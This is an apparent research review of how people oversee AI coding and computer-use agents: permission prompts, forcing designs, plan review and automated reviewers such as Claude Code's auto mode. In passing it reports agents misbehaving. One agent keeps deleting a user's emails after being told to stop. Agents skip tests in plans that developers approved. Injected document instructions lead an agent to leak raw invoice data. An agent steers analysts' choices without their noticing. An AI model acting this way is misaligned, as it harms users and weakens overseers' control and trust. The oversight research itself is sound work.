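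The data don't establish that the result was classic subconscious manipulation, which is what Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called it, according to 新智元. The agent's arguments were honest and in plain view, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give a reason for doing so, and few would add where they first heard it. The ownership ratings aren't obviously mistaken either, because they concern the final recommendation, on which the agent had a modest direct effect. Some of the repeated arguments may also be standard ones that any trained analyst would give, though that is a weaker explanation for near-verbatim wording.

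The answers show that an outsider can't measure the agent's influence by asking users. A manager who read these justifications would find competent reasons and, in most cases, no sign that they came from the agent.

People were unreliable at reporting what influenced them long before AI. In an older experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduates listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property and the neighborhood.

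### How far the trial can be trusted

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants, about a third of the sample, had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from seeing the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, so registering late gives incomplete protection. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is so large that no reasonable choice of analysis would remove it. It could matter more for the two effects that missed significance, where a small change in method might alter the result.

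A bigger limitation is that the agent was instructed to favor one side. Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, so the 86% may be higher than it would be with an agent that lays out both options. But when Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned positions, it still wasn't neutral, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, analysts would probably all see the agent favor the same options, whereas the trial varied them at random.

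The participants knew the methods but not farming, and they worked on one task with synthetic data for about an hour. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), so the trial offers little support for the idea that people who know a field well hold firmer views about what to measure. However, 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

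Expertise does seem to help when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science hiring assessment while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, though they finished less of the task. Experts can recognize an invalid analysis, but both options in the Anthropic trial were valid, so that skill gave the analysts no reason to object.

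### Is following a defensible suggestion a failure?

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. Both options were acceptable by design, so their work would pass a competent review whichever they picked. Someone with limited time to choose between two acceptable methods can sensibly take the one a well-informed assistant recommends, as people do with colleagues. The usual measures of oversight, such as detection rates, don't show a failure here because there were no errors to catch.

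The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. These analysts chose to work without AI, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 55% of 11 is only six people. Still, the gap is large enough that a manager choosing between the two groups on this evidence would probably pick the one with the agent, despite the agent's influence.

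That argument works if the choice between the options doesn't matter, but here it did. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost measure different things, and the choice between them could decide whether the service survived. The cooperative would be paying an analyst partly to notice that "productivity" was ambiguous and to ask the board what it meant. An analyst who accepts the agent's definition without considering the other one hasn't made an error, but the board never learns that there was a choice.

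Whether someone followed the suggestion is a poor test of oversight. A better test is whether they could have explained the alternative and what choosing it would have changed. Turner sets a similar standard for signing an analysis. By that standard, the 39% of decisions in which analysts took no position and asked nothing about alternatives are more troubling than the 86% agreement, which would include any analyst who weighed both options and sided with the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, which would at least show users that there is a choice.

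The consequences are worse for organizations than for individual analysts. A company asks two experts for separate opinions because their mistakes and preferences are likely to differ. If both use the same agent, and it nearly always favors the same options, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic's researchers warn of false consensus for this reason, including in AI safety research. A qualified person would have signed and believed each report, and a reviewer would find no errors in it.

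## Which interface designs make people check more?

In the farming trial, the agent usually stated its position before the analyst had taken one. An interface can instead ask for the person's answer first. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think as they decide. Other designs change what people review, when they review it, or how many reviews there are.

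### Thinking before the answer appears

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

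When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% of the time with a forcing design. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing design recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. For the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

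Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% found the right ingredient, compared with 56%). People who did better when the AI was wrong must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply roughly these success rates when it was right:

Suggestion shown immediately: (56% − 0.25 × 8%) / 0.75 = 72%

Forcing designs: (57% − 0.25 × 27%) / 0.75 = 67%

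If these rates held elsewhere, designs that force users to think would improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The five-point loss is uncertain, but it suggests saving these designs for decisions where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but no more mentally demanding. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by satisfaction score may choose a less protective design.

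Buçinca and colleagues report that designs that forced people to think mainly helped those with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, this group got the full decision right 11% of the time, up from 2%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

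Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people, particularly among those low in need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Depending on their group, participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both sets, or neither.

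The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group that answered no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions, which added no measurable mental load, but their data don't establish that these questions work better than asking none.

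### Approving a whole plan

Some agents propose a plan before they take any action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts for single actions, but these figures from Anthropic don't mean that people check plans 13 times as carefully. A plan contains many choices, and a user may send it back because of any of them. If a plan made 16 independent choices and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans without being any more careful:

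1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

Developers may also send a plan back for reasons of taste, because they want shorter steps, a different library or a feature they have only just thought of. None of these reasons means that the plan was harmful, and revising it takes little effort because the work hasn't started.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what sixteen developers said about plans. Each developer reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another in the Waypoint interface, which marks the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on each.

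| What the developer's comment concerned | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| How to build it | 7 | 6 |
| Questions and requests for detail | 14 | 25 |
| How the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

In the ordinary plan modes, 20 of the 54 comments asked for a change to the tests, the software's behavior or the way the agent would build it. Another 20 concerned presentation or steering. If rejections in Claude Code have a similar mix of causes, the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it is much weaker evidence of how many bad plans they catch.

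Waypoint doubled the first kind of comment, from 20 to 41. Average review time rose roughly in proportion, from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Fifteen of the 16 developers found it easier to give feedback in Waypoint, and they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone. Their scores on a comprehension quiz didn't improve significantly, so some of that willingness may have come from the format rather than better understanding.

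Plan review can become routine too. Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or proceeding without review. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In another system that requires engineers to approve a coding plan, they approved 82% of plans. They therefore rejected at most 18%, less than half the rate in Claude Code, so the rejection rate evidently depends on the product and the kind of work.

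A plausible plan can also mislead users. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither. Felder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Zhu and Cai point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that approving a high-level plan doesn't reveal errors in the details of later actions. For example, a user could approve a correct plan to "pay the card bill" and the agent could still enter the wrong amount.

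### Previews that show consequences

A prompt for a single action can also hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

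The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Detection rate | Harmless requests rejected | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
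| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

From the first design to the last, the detection rate rose by 31 percentage points, while the rejection rate for harmless requests rose by only six. So people were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse. But each decision took about twice as long, and the workload was much higher. For someone who gets 40 prompts a day, the total time would rise from 11 minutes to 22.

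Most of the gain came from showing more information. Adding the consequence statement ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") to the log raised detection by a further eight percentage points, but the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either design. The study had 20 people per design, and half the requests contained violations, so the detection rates themselves may not carry over to ordinary work.

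The results fit an older finding that *AI Watchdog* cites. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A diff also makes checking easier, which may help explain why the developers who inspected diffs in Wu and colleagues' survey were more careful with several kinds of action.

According to Hossain and colleagues, an interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors in an agent's activity log faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. The preview's reliability depends on the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no warning about the others.

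### Checkpoints during the task

Agents that operate a browser or desktop often show their work only at the end. If step 3 of 12 was wrong, the person has to find it and the agent has to redo everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, based on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long it takes to confirm a step, find a wrong one and redo it. They tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game.

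Checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. With checkpoints, tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, almost the same time when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more time when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people only had to consider the latest steps.

These results show how much time checkpoints save, not whether users catch more errors, and they depend on an agent that fails often. In the shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, so only about a third of runs would have been free of errors (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34). A more reliable agent would leave less work to redo, so the same checkpoints would save less time or none. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent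 is, which is sensible because time saved is a poor measure of the harm a mistaken payment can do.

Watching an agent continuously also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people could observe an agent on manipulative websites and approve or veto its actions. Hossain and colleagues report that this oversight helped avoid manipulation but added mental load and narrowed people's attention.

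### Prompts only for risky actions

If software asks only about actions that are risky or hard to reverse, people should be able to give each prompt more attention. Yan tested this in the experiment with a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants described earlier approved or denied all 18 actions. Another 44 people reviewed only ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless.

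The shorter list saved time but didn't improve detection. People who saw it blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who saw every prompt. They spent 120 seconds in total instead of 142, but 12 seconds per prompt instead of eight, so they seem to have looked longer at each one. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much habituation, the main problem a shorter list should solve, so any benefit might appear only after weeks of use.

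A third group of 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that saw every prompt (95% interval 8 to 32). Participants had personally approved nearly 90% of the unrequested actions that ran, so their rules were not what let most of them through. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel already protected. They may also have differed from the other groups, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this version.

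Asking users only about broad categories of risky actions doesn't reduce interruptions very much. Of the 18 actions, 13 involved spending, sending, deleting or private information, so asking about all of those would still interrupt the user for 72% of actions. To interrupt much less often, the software has to distinguish a $25 lounge pass nobody asked for from the airport ride the user requested, which requires judging what the user wants.

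### Delay, undo and required choice

Delayed sending and undo give people more time to correct an error, which can help even if they don't check more. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such designs, including drafts, dry runs, and recycle bins.

The length of the delay limits how many replies a user can check. Suppose an assistant sends 30 replies at once and the email program holds them for 30 seconds. At eight seconds per reply, the pace of the participants who saw every prompt in Yan's study, a user could read fewer than four before they all went out. If the program held them until the evening, the user would have time to read all 30, which would take four minutes.

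For deletions, an undo option is often better than a confirmation prompt, because it takes none of the user's time when the deletion was right. It fails if nobody notices that an invoice is missing before the trash empties, and it can't make a secret private again once someone has read it. It may also lead people to check less beforehand. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. That can be a reasonable use of time, although one of them said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer which actions a user can reverse, so that people know when they can leave checking until later.

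A required choice has no preselected option, so nothing happens until the person picks one. Permission prompts already work this way, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved 86% of the planted commands, so requiring a click doesn't ensure that people read what they're approving. A required choice seems more promising for pre-filled content. In the farming trial, the agent could have shown both measures of productivity side by side, with neither selected, and waited for an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested a stricter design, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. It did about as well as their other two forcing designs.

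### Enforced and requested confirmation

None of these designs works if the assistant can act without waiting for the user. Summer Yue told OpenClaw to confirm first, but her instruction was only text in the conversation, which the model could lose or ignore. Yan notes that the agent also kept deleting her emails when she told it to stop.

An enforced confirmation uses a program separate from the model. When the model proposes an action, such as a call to the email program's delete function, the separate program intercepts the call and shows the user a prompt. It passes the call on only if the user approves, regardless of what the model has forgotten. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing platform where coding agents can be set up this way, so that they need the user's approval before they write a file, run a command or submit a workflow.

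Enforcement also has gaps. The program must recognize which actions need a prompt. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the failure rate to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The program must also run only the action the user approved, so Hossain and colleagues' design checks again if the details change after the review.

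Approving a plan often doesn't force the agent to follow it. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all the accepted plans without supervision, then traced 51 changes that developers had requested. The agents failed to follow 7 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes and 2 of 33 with Waypoint. Most of the seven were tests or final checks in the plan that the agent never did, even though a developer might have approved the plan because of them.

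### Twenty good checks and 200 prompts

Enforcement guarantees that a prompt appears, but someone still has to read it. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' fullest preview, 200 prompts would take an hour and 50 minutes a day. Suppose a person can examine only 20 of them well, and assume that:

- 10 of the 200 actions are harmful;
- the person catches 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and approves everything else unread;
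- with risk-ranked prompting, software shows the 20 actions it considers riskiest and lets the other 180 run.

With uniform prompting, all 200 prompts look equally urgent, so the 20 that get a proper look are effectively a random sample. On average they include one harmful action (10 × 20/200), and the detection rate is 9%. With ranked prompting, it depends on how many harmful actions the software puts in the top 20:

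| Harmful actions among the 20 shown | Caught on average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (perfect ranking) | 9.0 | 90% |
| 7 | 6.3 | 63% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 1 (no better than chance) | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The 90% catch rate is probably too high. If the person caught 60% of what they examined, roughly the rate in Yan's study, every result would fall by a third. The assumption that people catch nothing in the prompts they barely read is too pessimistic. If they catch 5% of those, the late-session rate in Anthropic's experiment, uniform prompting reaches 13.5%. (This is close to that experiment's overall 13.6% only by coincidence.) To do better, a ranking then needs to put only two of the ten harmful actions in the top 20.

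But a ranking tends to repeat the same mistakes. If it rates a certain kind of file transfer as safe, nobody will review those transfers, and an attacker who learns this can exploit it repeatedly. With uniform prompting, each of those transfers has at least a small chance of being checked properly.

One remedy is to use 15 of the 20 checks on the riskiest actions and five on a random sample of the rest. If the top 15 contain six harmful actions, the random checks would find one of the other four only about every nine days (5 × 4/185 ≈ 0.11 a day), but over several months they would show what the ranking was missing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also planting known errors among the approvals to measure whether reviewers catch the errors they are shown. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load and having the system slow down, pause low-priority agents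 or add reviewers once prompts exceed that limit. In this example, the 21st-riskiest action would wait until the next day instead of running unchecked.

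## What changes when an automated reviewer replaces the prompt by default?

An automated reviewer makes most of the decisions on risky actions that ranked prompting leaves to a person. During 2026, Anthropic changed its reviewer in Claude Code from opt-in to the default.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By default, Claude Code still asked before every file edit and shell command, and developers had to turn on auto mode themselves. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Customers who run Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got auto mode at the start of June, according to *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). It became generally available on July 10.

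The default changed on August 14 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Large companies and cloud customers kept the old default for about six more weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, the switch took effect for third-party cloud providers on September 25 and for every plan and provider on September 28. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team the following week.

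Enterprise customers now have different defaults in different products. In Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing longer tasks to Claude, most of their tasks still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

| Where the session starts | Default if nobody has chosen a mode |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, any plan or cloud provider | Automated reviewer |
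| The same, in an organization with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration (for US health data) | Permission prompts |
| Claude Code run by a script, with nobody at the keyboard | Manual mode, which denies any action that would need approval |
| Cowork on an Enterprise plan | Permission prompts |
| Cowork's side panel in Chrome, on an Enterprise plan | Automated reviewer |

An administrator can change most of these defaults, and a developer in a terminal can return to Manual mode with one keystroke. But in Manual mode, the prompts for many shell commands and for approving a plan now include an option to approve and switch to auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

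### How the reviewer handles an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a failing test and push the result to the team's shared code. Claude reads some files and edits one in the project folder. Neither step normally reaches the reviewer, because auto mode allows reading and ordinary edits in that folder. Claude then tries to run the test. If the developer has a narrow rule that allows this exact command, it runs immediately. Otherwise, the reviewer decides. The reviewer's list of permitted actions includes ordinary pushes, even to the project's main branch.

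Suppose the push fails and Claude tries a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. The reviewer blocks it and gives Claude a reason, usually the name of the rule it matched. Claude can look for another way or ask the developer. If the developer answers "you can force-push", the block remains, because an approval has to name the branch as well as the action.

The reviewer is a second model. With each request, Claude Code sends it the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the actions Claude has taken, but not what those actions returned. This keeps text from a web page or file from influencing the reviewer directly, but it also means the reviewer has less information than Claude about what those actions found. Anthropic fills some of the gaps with separate checks. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether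 there is any and gives the reviewer the result.

By default, the reviewer blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also stops Claude from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. (At Bashi AI, where GitHub recorded agents' approvals as Manji's, that last rule could be hard to apply.)

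Users can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer then blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so context compaction can remove the message that states it, much as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw disappeared. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee that the limit will hold.

### When the person gets control back

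After the automated reviewer blocks actions three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode on again. Users can't change either threshold. When a script runs Claude Code without a way to show prompts, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

These limits help when the agent keeps trying something the reviewer blocks, but not when the reviewer approves a dangerous action, because no block brings the user back in. The user then has to notice the problem without being prompted.

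Some actions still go straight to a person for approval. Users can write "ask" rules, and an organization can require approval for particular connected services. 9to5Mac reports that Claude's Chrome side panel still shows a prompt for purchases and for sharing personal data. These prompts are rarer than the old ones and more often concern something important, so they resemble browser warnings, which most people heed. Future studies could test whether people read them more carefully.

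### Codex and Kiro keep the reviewer optional

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. According to a guide from May, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), Codex sent approval requests to the user unless the user changed a setting to send them to the reviewer. Amazon launched "Approve for me" in Kiro on November 10, and it was also off by default.

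| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, in most sessions | No, as of May 2026 | No |
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to act outside a restricted environment | Actions that none of the user's rules cover |
| Possible decisions | Run or block | Run or block | Run, block or ask the user |
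| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Prompts return after 3 steps in a row with a block |

Of the three, only Kiro's reviewer can pass an uncertain case straight to the user. In Codex, a user can approve a blocked action for one more try, but the reviewer checks it again and may still block it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex's reviewer also receives the results of earlier actions, which Claude Code withholds from its reviewer.

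In all three products, the automated reviewer interrupts people much less often than prompts did. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the restricted environment and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720.

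Giri and Raina report that in a week of use inside Amazon, Kiro's reviewer handled about 30% of actions and sent about 2% of those to the user, or about six in every 1,000 actions overall. In an earlier sample, Kiro had asked the user about 158 in every 1,000, though the two samples may have covered different users and work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a smaller change on a different measure for Claude Code, with Claude working nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

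Automated reviewers also approve nearly every request. Codex's reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it received, while Claude Code users approve 97%. For both reviewers and people, the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful actions they catch. In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review caught 90.3% of cases where the agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

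### Less harm among sessions already under suspicion

Anthropic's tester study compared people and auto mode on planted commands. It also compared them on real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a live database.

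Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't measure how often harm happens in ordinary use, because they leave out every session that wasn't flagged. They could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Here is an invented example in which the safety systems flag every harmful session, plus some harmless ones:

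| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions flagged by mistake | 937 | 2,562 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode looks much safer here only because it produces more false alarms. This could happen in practice, since sessions with fewer interruptions tend to run longer and contain more actions that might look suspicious. The published figures could also understate auto mode's advantage. If the safety systems flagged only 500 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be 12 harmful sessions instead of 63.

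A separate problem is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so developers might have used it for low-risk work and kept the prompts for production systems. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they involve systems where mistakes do more damage.

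It is also unclear how much checking the manual sessions involved. About half of Claude Code users had an allow rule for shell commands, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that never triggered a prompt. Because a model did the grading, harms that both the grader and the reviewer miss would not count against auto mode.

The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, because it covers real work and points in the same direction as the tester study. But these problems could explain all of a 2.6-fold difference. The gap in the tester study, 89% against 13.6%, is much harder to explain away. Anthropic could improve the production comparison by grading a random sample of all sessions and reporting harm per 1,000 actions, ideally for people who signed up just before and just after August 14.

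### What a person adds to the reviewer

In the tester study, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. People and auto mode together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

If people's mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). The commands auto mode missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognize too.

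The total of 943 also depends on who has the final say. The same decisions give very different results under other rules:

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Either the person or the reviewer can stop a command | 943 (89.6%) |
| The reviewer decides alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| The person decides, and can overrule the reviewer | 143 (13.6%) |
| Both must object to stop a command | 137 (13.0%) |

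Claude Code falls between these rules because users can approve many of the actions its reviewer blocks. People would presumably be more careful about a command that software had just refused than the testers were about an ordinary prompt, so the 13.6% figure is too pessimistic. But users who can overrule a good reviewer can also make the result worse.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

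An attentive expert might catch many more of the missed commands than the testers did. Catching 60% of the 116, roughly the share of unrequested actions that people blocked in Yan's study, would raise the total caught to about 1,007 (95.6%) and reduce the number of dangerous commands that got through to 46. That may be optimistic, since the 116 could be unusually hard cases. But we can't infer much about what such a person could do from the six that the testers caught, because most of the testers evidently weren't examining the commands closely.

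People also have an advantage in catching errors that the tester study didn't include, such as ordinary-looking actions that the user never agreed to. Because auto mode lets ordinary edits to project files through, it doesn't check whether the code is right. If Claude's edit makes a payroll program miscalculate overtime, no rule against dangerous actions applies, but a developer who reads the edit might catch the mistake.

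Expertise doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, though, as Herdagdelen and colleagues found in the farming trial. People probably add the most when they have information the automated reviewer lacks, such as what they meant by a request or what a correct overtime payment looks like.

### The case for replacing the prompt

Supporters of the new default argue that the prompts users are losing did little to catch harmful commands. If people catch about one planted command in seven and an automated reviewer catches nearly nine in ten, they say, keeping the prompts to preserve human control leads to more accidents and only makes users appear to be in control.

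They also point out that many people had already stopped using the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched to full access or allowed every command that begins with "python". For these users, an automated reviewer adds a check. When a Claude Code session enters auto mode, the software sets aside rules that allow any Python or Node script, so the reviewer checks those commands. A developer with one of these rules may therefore get more checking under the new default than in Manual mode, without changing anything.

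Another argument for a separate reviewer is that it only has to decide whether an action should run. The main agent's job is to finish the task, and Trębacz and colleagues note that this creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A user in a hurry faces the same pressure.

Finally, some work has to run when nobody is available to supervise it. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Nobody would have answered prompts during the seven hours in between. Nuro's realistic options were to use an automated check, run the agent without checks, or not run the job overnight, and it considered running without checks too dangerous.

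These arguments all compare auto mode with what typical users do, so they are less convincing for someone who reads every prompt. Even a user who catches 90% of obviously dangerous commands would lose almost nothing on those commands by switching to an automated reviewer that catches 89%. The loss would come from actions that look ordinary but aren't what the user wanted.

### What users may lose

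People who stop approving actions may lose the skill to judge them. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work. The study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, raises the concern that relying on Claude may erode the technical skills needed to supervise it. One engineer said that fast, easy output made it harder to take the time to learn something.

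The concern about losing skill applies to relying on AI in general, and permission prompts are probably a weak remedy. A person who approves 97% of prompts without reading them isn't practicing the skill. Reading finished code or occasionally doing a task by hand seems more likely to maintain it, and a user can do either in auto mode.

A more direct effect is that users know less about what happened. With prompts, even a user who approves everything sees that the agent is about to delete a folder, and may remember it when a file turns out to be missing. Under auto mode, that user would have to follow the session as it runs or read it afterward to learn of the deletion. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the new default removes some conversations about the task as well as prompts about commands. Users then have fewer chances to notice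 that there is something to decide. In the farming trial, the missing question was what the board meant by "productivity".

One simple way to limit this loss is to label the actions that the reviewer allows. Kiro's command-line version marks them "Approved for you", so the record shows which decisions the user didn't make.

The new default also gives Anthropic more say in what counts as risky. Its rules allow pushes to a project's main branch, for example, while a cautious team might want a person to approve each one. In Vorwerck's interviews, which Anthropic published to promote auto mode, experienced users disagree with the standard rules. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The engineer at Nuro switches back to manual approval before Claude sends his colleagues comments on their code.

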